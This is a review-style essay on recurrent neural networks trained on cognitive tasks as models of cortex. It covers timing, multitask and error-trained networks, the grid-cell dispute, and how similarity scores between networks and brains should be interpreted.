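The cycling study required networks to run similar dynamics at different speeds. Mehrdad Jazayeri's group studied the same ability in tasks that tested monkeys' timing. Time is a useful test case because, as Bayones and colleagues point out, the brain has to generate or track it internally rather than get it from a stimulus.

Wang, Narain and colleagues trained monkeys to produce intervals of different lengths in *Flexible timing by temporal scaling of cortical responses* (2018). Neurons in medial frontal cortex had complicated firing patterns that stretched or shrank to fit the interval. In state space, the population's activity followed a similar path at a different speed for each interval. Networks trained on the task did the same, and their speed depended on the strength of a constant input.

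Two units that inhibit each other with weight 2 show how an input can do this. Suppose both receive the same constant input, and let δ be the small difference between their activities. Linearising around the state where they are equal gives

$$\tau\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx (2d - 1)\,\delta$$

where d is the slope of the units' response curve at that state. With d = 1, the difference grows at a rate of 1/τ. An input that pushes both units onto a flatter part of the curve, where d = 0.75, halves the rate, so the difference takes twice as long to reach any given threshold. No connection has changed. This is the same principle by which context turned the selection vector in the network of 2013.

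In *Flexible sensorimotor computations through rapid reconfiguration of cortical dynamics* (2018), Remington, Narain and colleagues had monkeys measure an interval and then, depending on the rule in force, reproduce it or produce a proportionally longer one. A dynamical system can change its speed through its starting state or through its input. The recorded paths of neural activity were consistent with the brain using both, with the measured interval setting the starting state and the rule acting like a sustained input. This hypothesis is more specific than a claim of general likeness because it predicts which paths should be displaced from one another and in what order.

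In *Bayesian computation through cortical latent dynamics* (2019), Sohn, Narain and colleagues examined why people and monkeys, when reproducing an uncertain time interval, shift their answer towards the average of the intervals they have experienced. This bias reduces their overall error. In frontal cortex, the states of neural activity that represented different intervals lay along a curve. Reading them out along a straight axis squeezes the ends of the range towards the middle, which produces the bias. Trained networks developed a similar curve, and the team could manipulate the networks to test whether the curve caused the bias.

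These comparisons are stronger than a match along a choice axis, because they concern the speed, order and curvature of paths and link them to behaviour. But the task itself accounts for part of the match. Any system that reaches the same threshold later must move more slowly, take a longer path or start further back, so the informative result is which of these occurs. The evidence for the source of the speed change is also less direct, because the experimenters set the constant input in the networks but could only infer it in the monkeys.

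### One network, many tasks

Each network described so far learned one task, while an animal uses the same cortex for many. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks that involved memory, decisions, categories and suppressing responses. Groups of units came to specialise in particular processes, and a network could sometimes perform a task when given a combination of the instructions for other tasks.

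Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), used fixed-point analysis to identify the patterns of dynamics that recurrent networks reuse across tasks. These patterns, which they call dynamical motifs, include attractors, decision boundaries and rotations. For example, several tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of stable states. When the units could have only positive activity, separate clusters of units carried the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired performance on the tasks that relied on it.

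Networks trained on many tasks have been compared with brains much less thoroughly than networks trained on movement or timing. Yang and colleagues compared how selective their units were for different tasks with the selectivity of recorded prefrontal neurons. The two were similar when the networks had learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning. This comparison covers the spread of responses among single units but does not test the dynamics. Driscoll and colleagues worked only with artificial networks, so the motifs remain a prediction about cortex. Testing it properly would require recording the same neurons while an animal performs several tasks that should share a motif and others that should not.

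Success on many tasks doesn't guarantee realistic behaviour either. *Setting up for failure* notes that both groups' networks can perform memory tasks with several items but don't make the mistakes typical of people and animals.

### Training on mistakes

*Setting up for failure* addresses this problem by changing the training target. In the task, a subject sees two coloured items and, after a delay, is cued to report the colour of one of them. Because of the swap errors mentioned earlier, the answers form two peaks, one around each item's colour. An ordinary squared-error loss favours a single peak around the correct answer. Two obvious ways to provoke swaps in a trained network, adding noise and moving the items closer together, did not produce the second peak.

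The study instead uses a training method from diffusion models, the AI systems that generate images by gradually removing noise. The network learns to turn noise step by step, during the final delay, into an answer drawn from the full two-peaked distribution. This training takes far more trials than any laboratory could collect, so the researchers generated artificial ones with a statistical model of swap errors. They tuned that model by hand to match typical behaviour, so the networks learned from a description of the subjects' errors rather than directly from their responses.

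The study compared the networks with existing cortical recordings from two macaques that swapped items on roughly 10% of trials. Before the cue, the states for the possible colours of the upper item formed a ring in one plane of state space, and those for the lower item formed a ring in a perpendicular plane. During the cue, the planes turned until they were parallel, and they stayed that way. Networks trained to make swaps at a realistic rate showed the same rapid and lasting alignment. In networks trained for the best performance, the planes did not align fully. In networks trained with the diffusion method but without swaps, they did not align as quickly, which suggests that the errors, and not only the unusual training procedure, made the difference.

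This result is striking because the planes come from trials on which the monkeys answered correctly. Learning to make mistakes changed how the networks represented items even when they made none. When the cue was a location instead of an item's number, the alignment appeared only if nearby items were more likely to swap, as they are in experiments on people. That version has no matching monkey recordings yet, but it predicts more swaps when the two planes are already partly aligned before the cue. The study does not explain why training on errors produces the right geometry, and it matches the monkeys on only a few features of that geometry in one task.

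### Noise and the cost of activity

Errors are one way to make a training target more like an animal's situation. Another is to impose the limits under which neurons work. Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations*, trained 250 networks across 25 combinations of two such limits. One was the strength of the noise in each unit. The other was a penalty on firing, with strength λ, in the loss

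$$L = \int_{\text{reward}} H\,dt + \frac{\lambda}{2}\int_{\text{trial}} |\mathbf r|^2\,dt$$

where H measures how wrong the output is during the reward period. The second term stands for the energy that activity costs.

In the task, a colour appears first, followed by a shape that is either thick or thin. Two of the four pairings of colour and shape earn a reward, and neither feature alone predicts it. Width is always irrelevant, and colour becomes relevant only once the shape has appeared. A network could therefore represent every feature it is shown, suppress width, or suppress width and also keep the colour signal weak until it is needed.

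The networks performed well under nearly all combinations of noise and penalty, but their internal activity varied widely. With little noise and a low penalty, they represented every feature strongly. With a lot of noise and a low penalty, they suppressed width but still represented colour early. With moderate levels of both, they represented width and early colour only weakly.

Stroud and colleagues compared these networks with 376 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, recorded from the monkeys' first session on the task so that changes during learning could be seen. Over the sessions, the combination of colour and shape became easier to decode, while width and early colour became harder. Of the three main types of network, only those with moderate noise and cost changed in all these ways. Recordings made only after training, like those of 2013, cannot show whether an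 irrelevant signal in the neurons grew, shrank or stayed the same during learning.

The networks also suggest how a circuit can keep information that it does not yet express. Their units fire only when their input drive exceeds a threshold. In two-unit networks trained with moderate noise and a moderate penalty on activity, the colour input tended to push the units below that threshold. The units then stopped firing, so they incurred no penalty and a decoder found no colour signal. But their hidden states still differed between colours and could affect the response when the shape arrived. Spike recordings do not show such hidden states, so any evidence for them in the monkeys has to be indirect.

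The match was imperfect, for example in how well shape could be decoded after learning. eLife, which published the study, labels its evidence incomplete. A deeper problem is that networks whose input weights started at zero changed over learning much like the high-noise networks, while those whose input weights started large behaved like the low-noise ones. So a modeller who sees one of these patterns in a monkey cannot tell from the decoding results alone whether it reflects the noise in the animal's neurons or how strongly the stimuli drove them before training.

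## Resemblance to recordings: the dispute over grid cells

Most of the matches described so far concern whole populations of neurons. For grid cells, researchers have reported something bolder, that training reproduces the firing patterns of single neurons. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each one fires when the animal is at any of the points of a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers also call the lattice hexagonal, because each point has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in one module share a spacing and orientation, and the spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire at one or several locations with no regular pattern.

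Many neuroscientists think grid cells serve path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Modellers had long produced grids by wiring networks by hand, so that each unit excited its near neighbours and inhibited those farther away. Such models show how a circuit could make grids, but not why a brain would have them. Training networks instead seemed to offer an explanation. If a network trained only to path-integrate develops grids, perhaps the brain has them because path integration requires them.

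### Grids in trained networks

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 tanh units to output a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. Some units came to fire at locations that formed a regular grid, and others fired along walls or in bands, as some entorhinal neurons do. The wall units appeared earlier in training than the grid units, and the two types mature in the same order in young rats.

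However, the networks' lattices in square arenas tended to be rectangular, while rats have triangular ones there. The networks also did not produce lattices of several sizes. Cueva and Wei also reported that grids appeared only when they added noise to the units and penalised high activity.

In the same year, Banino and colleagues published a larger model in *Nature*. They trained it to output the activity of simulated place cells, each with a single smooth bump of activity around its own location. Grid-like units appeared in a layer between the recurrent units and the output, where dropout switched off a random half of the units at each training step. However, a later analysis by Sorscher and colleagues found that these units scored no higher for grid structure than smoothed random noise. Their activity also usually froze when the simulated animal walked beyond the walls of the training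 arena, whereas real grid cells keep firing in a pattern.

In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), Sorscher, Mel and colleagues proposed an explanation of which lattices appear and when. They expanded it in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). They also trained networks to output place-cell activity, but did not let the networks' units have negative activity. They gave each simulated place cell a surround, a ring around its preferred location where its target activity was below zero. Many units then developed regular triangular grids.

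### Why the lattice is triangular

The theory considers one unit at a time. Let **g** be the unit's firing map, a list of its activity at every location, and let P be a table of what every simulated place cell should do at every location. The best map is the one from which a weighted copy can most accurately reproduce P, with a penalty c for negative activity:

$$\min_{\mathbf g}\ \left|P - \mathbf g\mathbf g^{\mathsf T}P\right|^2 + c(\mathbf g), \qquad \mathbf g^{\mathsf T}\mathbf g = 1$$

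Without the penalty, the answer is the leading principal component of P. If the place fields cover the arena evenly and all have the same shape, the components are approximately plane waves, which look like parallel stripes of high and low activity. The leading component consists of the stripes that contribute most to the shape of a place field.

For a plain Gaussian bump of width σ, the contribution of stripes with spatial frequency k is proportional to exp(−σ²k²/2). It is largest at k = 0, which means uniform activity and no stripes at all. Now subtract a second bump that is twice as wide and a quarter as high. The contribution becomes proportional to

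$$e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

which is zero at k = 0 and peaks near k = 0.96/σ. The winning stripes are then about 6.5σ apart, or 78 centimetres for a σ of 12 centimetres.

Stripes in every direction do equally well, so without the penalty a unit can settle on any mixture of them, and the patterns are irregular. The penalty favors triangular lattices because they need less negative activity relative to their peaks. Two cosine waves at right angles add up to a square lattice with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2, while three waves at 120 degrees to one another can form a triangular lattice with peaks of 3 and troughs of only −1.5.

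Sorscher and colleagues found the predicted patterns in three kinds of network. One was a feedforward network that received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration. Wide place fields without a surround gave square grids, because only a few waves aligned with the walls fit into the arena. Adding a surround gave irregular patterns, and adding a surround while also preventing negative activity gave triangular grids.

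### More than 11,000 networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the claim that path integration produces grids. Using code from the earlier papers, they trained more than 11,000 networks with different unit types, training methods, starting weights and outputs. They counted a network as path-integrating if its position error was below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of sixfold symmetry.

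Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but few had even one grid-like unit. The paper's text gives no overall percentage for either. Whether grids developed depended on what the networks were trained to output. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or Gaussian place fields did not develop them. Grids appeared with a target called a difference of softmaxes, which is a narrow bump minus a wide one, each scaled so that its values sum to one across the place cells.

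The earlier papers had described the target as a difference of two Gaussians of equal height, but their code used softmaxes. Networks trained on the equal-height version developed no grids. The formula above suggests that this is because the wide Gaussian outweighs the narrow one at equal heights, so uniform activity again dominates. Schaeffer and colleagues then searched closely among the differences of Gaussians for which the theory allows grids. Only one of 1,086 runs did at least as well as the softmax networks, and two runs that differed from it only in their random seed did poorly.

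They also kept the settings that worked best but made the simulated place cells more realistic, with several fields each and a range of widths. The networks tracked position as accurately as before, but the grids disappeared. Almost all networks with the original softmax target had a single grid spacing rather than several modules. That spacing grew with the width of the target fields, as the theory implies, so modellers set the spacing when they choose the width.

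The team concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so grids should have been more common than in a random sample of possible networks. However, the settings it lists do not include the noise and activity penalty that Cueva and Wei had found necessary, so the lack of grids in its coordinate-output networks does not contradict their result.

### The reply, and the exchange since

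Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. Their opponents, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), give the fullest account of the exchange in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By that account, Sorscher and colleagues took the objection to be about hidden fine-tuning and answered that the theory already explained the new results. They added that Gaussian targets could produce lattices under particular settings, and that the softmax target worked over a range of widths.

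The central argument is partly convincing. The 2023 theory paper calls both nonnegative activity and a surround essential, so the theory did not predict triangular grids in most of the networks that lacked grids. Those networks are evidence against the claim that path integration is enough to produce grids, but not against the theory. The failed runs that met the theory's conditions are harder to explain, because they show that those conditions do not reliably produce grids in trained networks.

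Schaeffer and colleagues tested the other two points. The code released with the reply did produce square lattices from Gaussian targets, but it used an architecture like Banino's with 50% dropout. Reducing the dropout removed the lattices without harming path integration. In the simpler architecture, they tried Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres and found nothing more grid-like than smoothed noise. For the softmax target, the reply covered widths from 11 to 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 8 to 20 and found that grids depended strongly on the width. Both findings can be true, since grids can be stable between 11 and 13 centimetres but not across the wider range.

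The two sides agree on more than their exchange suggests. Sorscher's feedforward network produced lattices without path integration, and the 2023 theory paper acknowledges that grid cells do not by themselves imply path integration. The lattice therefore comes mainly from the shape of the target and the ban on negative activity. Path integration may still matter for how the grids align. In a 2026 response to reviewers of *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington point out that comparable models without path integration produce grids at orientations 30 degrees apart, which nobody has observed in animals. Models that combine path integration with efficient coding can produce a module whose grids share the same axes.

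It is also unclear whether the grid units do the path integration in these networks. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units, position tracking got much worse, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. In 2023, Schøyen and colleagues concluded that band-like units, rather than grid units, do the path integration in similar networks.

Closer comparison with recordings did not settle the dispute. Sorscher's team used its network's units to predict the firing maps of 778 entorhinal neurons in rats, and the units did almost as well as neurons from another animal. Random maps with the same averages and spatial correlations as the real ones also did almost as well, which showed that a nearly perfect score required no grid mechanism. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues offered a related explanation for high scores in an earlier study. Networks whose activity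 varied along more dimensions predicted the neurons better, perhaps because the regression had more patterns to combine.

Several later models add other requirements. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires that a step of a given length move the network's state equally far whatever the step's direction, and finds this constraint crucial for triangular grids. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) adds a similar objective. Schaeffer's group obtained several grid modules without any place-cell targets by training networks to path-integrate while keeping their states for different locations well separated.

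*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (2025) still uses the older description, reporting the "spontaneous" formation of grids in a network that learned to path-integrate and predict its future sensory state. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) finds that connecting a network that develops grid cells to one that develops place cells does not make both types emerge together. A method that produces one cell type may therefore be weak evidence about how the larger circuit works.

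### Choices made after the result is known

Everyone in this dispute knew what grid cells look like before training a network, which makes a network that produces grids weaker evidence that path integration explains them. Suppose that one combination of settings in 100 produces grids for reasons unrelated to path integration. A researcher who tries 300 combinations has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that produces grids. If the paper describes only that network, readers cannot tell whether the task itself produced the grids. This can happen without bad faith, because researchers ordinarily adjust a model until it works.

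A reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article similarly objected in 2026 that modellers will tend to find support for whatever function they started with if they search for settings that produce grids and also use the grids to infer what the cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that a theory that works only in a certain range of settings is a theory about that range, and can still be useful. They recommended varying the settings systematically and limiting claims accordingly. They also conceded that they had overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration.

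Their reply is reasonable, since the brain may well operate within a narrow range. But that range then becomes part of the hypothesis and needs its own evidence. Ruling out negative activity is easy to justify, because neurons cannot fire at negative rates. The surround is harder to justify, because recorded place cells do not have one. Sorscher and colleagues describe it as a feature of the input to place cells, which the cells' firing might not reveal, but it is still an assumption chosen partly because it works.

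Reporting every trained network would help by showing how many attempts a success took. The proportion with grids would not settle the question on its own, because it depends on which settings the researcher tried. Larger surveys of trained networks have the same problem. It is more informative to report which changes remove the grids but leave path integration intact, and whether the same targets produce grids without path integration. For the softmax networks, using realistic place cells is one such change, and the feedforward network shows that grids do not require path integration.

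Researchers can also choose settings to obtain one property and then test the network on others. The softmax networks have had mixed results on such tests. They fail to develop several modules. But in 2025, Redman and colleagues found small differences in spacing and orientation among grid cells within a single module, and another reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article pointed out that Sorscher's network, published earlier, showed roughly similar variation.

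## Populations of trained networks: what they share and where they differ

The dispute over grid cells made clear that researchers cannot tell from a single network whether a feature comes from the task or from the network's training. Some therefore train hundreds or thousands of networks on one task, with different random starting weights and sometimes different designs, and compare how they work inside. If every network develops a feature, the task may require it, in which case a brain that performs the task should have it too. But if some networks perform just as well without the feature, the task alone does not explain why a brain has it.

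### Scoring the likeness of two networks

To compare two networks, a researcher gives both the same inputs and records each one's activity in a table, with one row for each moment of each trial and one column for each unit. The units of one network have no counterparts in the other, so a similarity score has to compare whole tables without pairing their columns.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first reduces each table to its leading principal components, usually enough to keep about 95% of the variance. It then applies canonical correlation analysis, the method Sussillo and colleagues used to compare their networks with motor cortex. The score is the average of the resulting correlations. A pattern in the discarded components doesn't affect the score, even if the network's output depends on it.

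Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each network's states are at every pair of moments. If X and Y are the two tables, with each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\left\|X^{\mathsf T}Y\right\|_F^2}{\left\|XX^{\mathsf T}\right\|_F\left\|YY^{\mathsf T}\right\|_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one table is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

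CKA depends mostly on the patterns with the largest variance. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, showed why by replacing one principal component of a dataset, number *k*, with noise of the same variance. The CKA between the original and the damaged copy is then approximately

$$\frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

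where λ_i is the variance along component *i*. Suppose a dataset has two components, with 90% and 10% of the variance, and noise replaces the smaller one. CKA is still 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. Angular Procrustes, a score that rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and converts the remaining angle into a number between 0 and 1, falls to about 0.71. If the smaller component carried the rule of the task, the copy would have lost the rule entirely and still look almost perfect by CKA.

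Neither SVCCA nor CKA depends on the order of events. Shuffling the rows of both tables in the same way destroys all information about which state follows which, but it leaves both scores unchanged.

Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) compares how activity changes from one step to the next. For each network, it combines the current activity with copies from earlier steps and finds the matrix A that best predicts the next step. The distance between networks *x* and *y* is

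$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_{C}\left\|A_x - C A_y C^{-1}\right\|_F$$

where C can be any rotation or reflection. A distance of zero means that the two fitted systems are the same apart from the orientation of their axes. The fit uses only activity that the networks actually produced, so it can miss dynamics in parts of state space they never visited. It also uses no record of the inputs, so regularities in the input can end up in A along with the effects of the recurrent connections. And because the size of the distance depends on how many past steps and dimensions the researcher includes, a single value means little without a baseline.

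### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained the ordinary, or "vanilla", recurrent network and three gated designs common in machine learning, including the LSTM and the GRU. In gated designs, extra learned signals control how much of its old state each unit keeps. The team combined each of the four designs with two response curves (tanh, and a rectified curve that is zero below a threshold and a straight line above it), three network sizes and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 resulting configurations from 30 random starts, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

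The three tasks were the three-bit memory, producing a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input, and a version of the 2013 context task in which the network had to output the running total of whichever noisy stream was relevant.

When compared with SVCCA, the networks fell into groups by design and response curve on all three tasks, but their fixed points were much more alike. For the memory task, the team reduced each network to a graph by starting it 100 times close to each fixed point and recording how often the activity went on to each of the others. The graphs were very similar across designs and response curves, with the same eight memories and connecting saddles that Sussillo and Barak had found. On the sine wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, and activity circled it at close to the required rate. On the context task, every design formed an approximate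 line attractor and added up evidence along it, essentially as described in 2013.

The agreement had exceptions. On the context task, the arrangement of fixed points along the line differed between networks with different response curves, and the gated networks spread the running total over many slow directions, while the vanilla networks used one. The graph comparison required equal numbers of fixed points, so the team discarded the memory networks that had an unusual number of them. These made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the networks most likely to have found a different solution.

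Some of the agreement follows from the tasks, since stable points are the simplest way to hold any one of eight outputs. The survey also showed that four quite different sets of equations nearly always led to this arrangement, rather than to an alternative such as holding the memory in an oscillation.

The SVCCA results are more troubling. On the context task, a trained and an untrained vanilla network could score as more similar than two trained networks with different response curves. On average, trained and untrained rectified networks were closer to each other than to tanh networks. A high SVCCA score between a network and cortex might therefore reflect the choice of response curve more than anything the network learned. An untrained network is a useful control for this, and the 2015 motor cortex study included one.

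Maheswaranathan and colleagues also point out that the meaning of a match depends on whether the matching feature varies between networks. If nearly every network that performs the context task has a line attractor, then we should expect signs of one in cortex, and finding them does not favour one network over another as a model. A feature that differs between designs could be better evidence of which design resembles the brain, but only if the score measures that feature and not the response curve.

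### Different solutions from the same settings

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety, even among networks of the same design. They began with a network of two units and four weights, which had to move from the state (1, 0) to the state (0, 1) in ten units of time. The loss depended only on the network's state at the end of that time. After training from 10,000 random starts, some networks had a stable point near the target, some cycled through the target repeatedly, and some passed through it once and then decayed to zero. Some solutions formed a continuous family in the space of possible weights, while others lay in disconnected regions, so the random starting weights largely determined where training ended.

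They then trained 400 vanilla networks, with between 20 and 50 units, on each of three timing and memory tasks. In one task, two pulses came 20 to 50 steps apart, and the network had to produce its own pulse the same interval after the second. In some networks, the activity followed a single path during both intervals. The first pulse started it moving towards the output, and the second shifted it to another point on the path, from which it reached the output after the right delay. In other networks, the activity circled until the second pulse sent it to a different region of state space.

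Both solutions worked on every interval used in training, but they behaved differently on unfamiliar trials. If the second pulse came too late, a network with a single path produced its output anyway, because its activity was already moving toward that output. A network whose activity circled could keep circling until the pulse arrived. In another task, the networks had to compare the strengths of two pulses separated by a delay. Some held the strength of the first pulse at slow points, while others held it in an oscillation, which the memory networks of 2019 rarely if ever did.

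Turner and colleagues classified all 400 networks by merging states that had the same output and the same responses to past and future inputs, which reduced each network to a small graph. On the interval task, four graphs accounted for 93% of the networks. A classifier given only activity from ordinary trials could predict a network's type better than chance, but it confused the two most common types, which behave alike until after the output pulse. Recordings from animals that perform only the trained task have the same limitation, and adding unusual trials would be an easy way to reduce it.

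Both surveys can be right, because the amount of variety depends on the task. When Turner and colleagues trained networks on the context task, those networks also differed only in degree. The team says it does not know why some tasks allow several solutions, but conjectures that the reason is when the output matters. The 2019 tasks specify a meaningful output at every moment, which constrains the whole path, while the three new tasks specify one only at the end of the trial.

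*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, a later and smaller study, shows both patterns within a single task. Its 20 networks were trained identically to switch their average activity between four rhythms. The loss measured only how much of the output's power lay in the right frequency band. To change rhythm, the networks used different units, shifted the average level of activity, or changed the relative timing of units so that some contributions cancelled. The mechanisms used for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs, but in every run the slowest rhythm had a largely separate population of units.

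Turner and colleagues also tried gated networks on the interval task. The most common solution among the GRU networks did not appear in any of the 400 vanilla networks. Even a large survey of one design can therefore miss a solution that is common in another.

### What makes networks more alike

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the causes of this variation and measured solution degeneracy in three ways. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering several bits, comparing two pulses across a delay, producing sine waves and path integration. Each condition had 50 networks with different starting weights. Training stopped soon after a network reached a set level of error, so networks in the same condition performed about equally well.

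For behaviour, it doubled the length of the delay or the trial and calculated the standard deviation of the networks' errors. For dynamics, it used the average DSA distance between pairs of networks. As a baseline, it split the activity of a single network in two and compared the halves. The resulting distances were about a tenth of those between different networks. For connections, it used

$$d(W_1, W_2) = \min_P\left\|W_1 - P^{\mathsf T}W_2P\right\|_F$$

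where P renumbers the units, so that two networks that differ only in the numbering of their units have a distance of zero.

The team then varied four things:

| Change | Dynamics | Connections | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
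| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank connections | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding input and output channels. In the delay task, they also lengthened the delay or required a second output. Harder tasks moved the weights farther from their random starting values, which may be why the weights of different networks also ended up farther apart. Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's activity for the task. A network with little feature learning changes its weights only slightly and relies on patterns its random connections happen to produce. Networks with strong feature learning did worse and less consistently on longer trials, which the team thinks may reflect overfitting to the training trials.

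The effect of size is hard to test separately because larger networks normally do less feature learning. The team therefore rescaled the weights and learning rates to keep feature learning roughly constant across sizes. Without this adjustment, increasing a network's size can make its dynamics more variable.

These results depend on the similarity measure. When the team used SVCCA instead of DSA, the same four changes did not have consistent effects. A claim that harder tasks make networks "more alike" is incomplete unless it names the measure.

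Huang and colleagues present their results as support for the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins set out in 2024. According to the principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. The idea appeals to neuroscientists because it would explain why artificial networks resemble brains. In the survey, networks trained on harder tasks were more alike in their dynamics and behaviour, as the principle predicts, but less alike in their connections. Some of the effect on dynamics may come from the measure, because the baseline distance within a single network was also lower at the hardest level than at the easiest on all four tasks. For the memory task, it fell from about 0.012 to about 0.008.

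*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems about layered networks. Suppose that, in each of two neighbouring layers, a linear map converts one network's activity into another's. A rectified unit puts a bend in the next layer's response at the point where the unit switches on, and no linear map can remove a bend. The bends in the two networks must therefore line up, which means that individual units match apart from their scale. If every solution needs at least *m* of the *d* units in a layer, at least *m*/*d* of them must match. A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal networks, linear agreement in the last layer implies linear agreement in the earlier ones.

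Yamins and Nayebi conclude that for hard enough tasks the choice of similarity score matters little, and that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable. The mathematics supports this for networks with few units to spare, but it is much less clear that it applies to cortex, or to a network that uses 128 units to remember three bits. The theory also measures a task's difficulty by how many units a given design needs for it, so a task counts as hard partly because it allows few alternative solutions.

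Animals vary too. *Learning flexible decision-making in rats and recurrent neural networks* (Chang, 2025) compared networks with rats learning to select and add up evidence according to context. Networks of 100 units all learned in much the same way, but networks of 20 units varied as much as the rats, both in learning speed and in the solutions they reached. Almost all the networks first formed a line attractor and only later learned to use context, and the rats learned in the same order. This order is less surprising in the rats, because their trainers taught them the task in stages, while the networks faced the full task from the start.

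The 20-unit and 100-unit networks were trained on the same task, so the uniformity of the larger ones came at least partly from their size. A modeller who had trained only the 100-unit networks might have mistakenly concluded that the task has one natural solution. The match at 20 units suggests that networks can be too uniform to be good models of a group of animals. It does not show that a rat's decision circuit is like a 20-unit network, since a different size or penalty might produce similar variety.

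### What a high score against a brain shows

Similarity scores between a network and a brain are even harder to interpret than scores between two artificial networks, because nobody knows the brain's mechanism. Cloos and colleagues tested several scores with datasets that had no mechanism. They started with random noise and adjusted its individual values to make it more similar to recordings from monkeys, including those of 2013. As the score rose, they checked how well a decoder could read the task variables from the adjusted noise.

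For recordings from the frontal eye field in a similar task, the noise could reach a CKA close to 1 while a decoder still recovered the context less well from the noise than from the real neurons. Linear regression without safeguards against overfitting had the same problem. No single threshold for a good score applied to every measure and dataset. For the 2013 recordings, the score at which the noise contained most of the information about context ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, that score was about 0.5 for the 2013 recordings but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field recordings.

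The experiment shows only that a high score does not guarantee that the task variables are present. Nobody would propose adjusted noise as a model of cortex, and a network that performs the task must contain those variables somewhere. A more serious problem for ordinary modelling may be that the measures also gave conflicting results for real candidates. When Cloos and colleagues compared trained recurrent networks with the two sets of frontal recordings, the ranking of the networks depended on the measure used, and so did whether they scored better than altered copies of the neural data.

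Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain mathematically how networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity. In a linear network with one hidden layer, the output for input **x** is W₂W₁**x**. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden activity from W₁**x** to QW₁**x**. They used this freedom to arrange the hidden states for a small set of items into the shape of an elephant without affecting the network's answers. They did much the same with a nonlinear network that recognises handwritten digits, keeping its answer for every training image.

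Linear regression, a common way of scoring models against brains, could sometimes predict one network's hidden activity well from another's, even when the two computed different functions. The score depended mainly on how much irrelevant information each network carried, and only slightly on whether their functions matched.

Some pressures do tie activity to the task. Take the smallest case, one hidden unit, an input of 1 and a target output of 1, so that the two weights must satisfy w₂w₁ = 1. Add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight. For small σ, the expected squared error is about

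$$\sigma^2\left(w_1^2 + w_2^2\right)$$

which is 2σ² for the weights (1, 1) and about 100σ² for (10, 0.1). Noise in the weights thus favours small, balanced weights. In larger linear networks, Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions most robust to such noise all have the same pattern of similarities among their hidden states, and that the training data determine this pattern. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does the demand to perform well on new data.

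Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, defend brain-model scores and propose that a model should pass if its activity differs from a brain's by no more than brain activity differs between individuals. This gives the score a meaningful ceiling, which most papers omit or put in a supplement. Models have come close to this ceiling on some recordings from visual and entorhinal cortex, but remain far below it in dorsomedial frontal cortex.

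They also answer the objection that a score stops being useful once researchers aim for it. Scores on several benchmarks have levelled off or fallen, whereas they should have risen steadily if they were easy to exploit. The largest improvements came from models that were better at their tasks. Different scores have often supported the same general conclusions about which kinds of model do best. In response to the suspicion that high-dimensional activity scores well whatever it represents, they cite a simple recurrent network that predicts entorhinal neurons well with low-dimensional activity.

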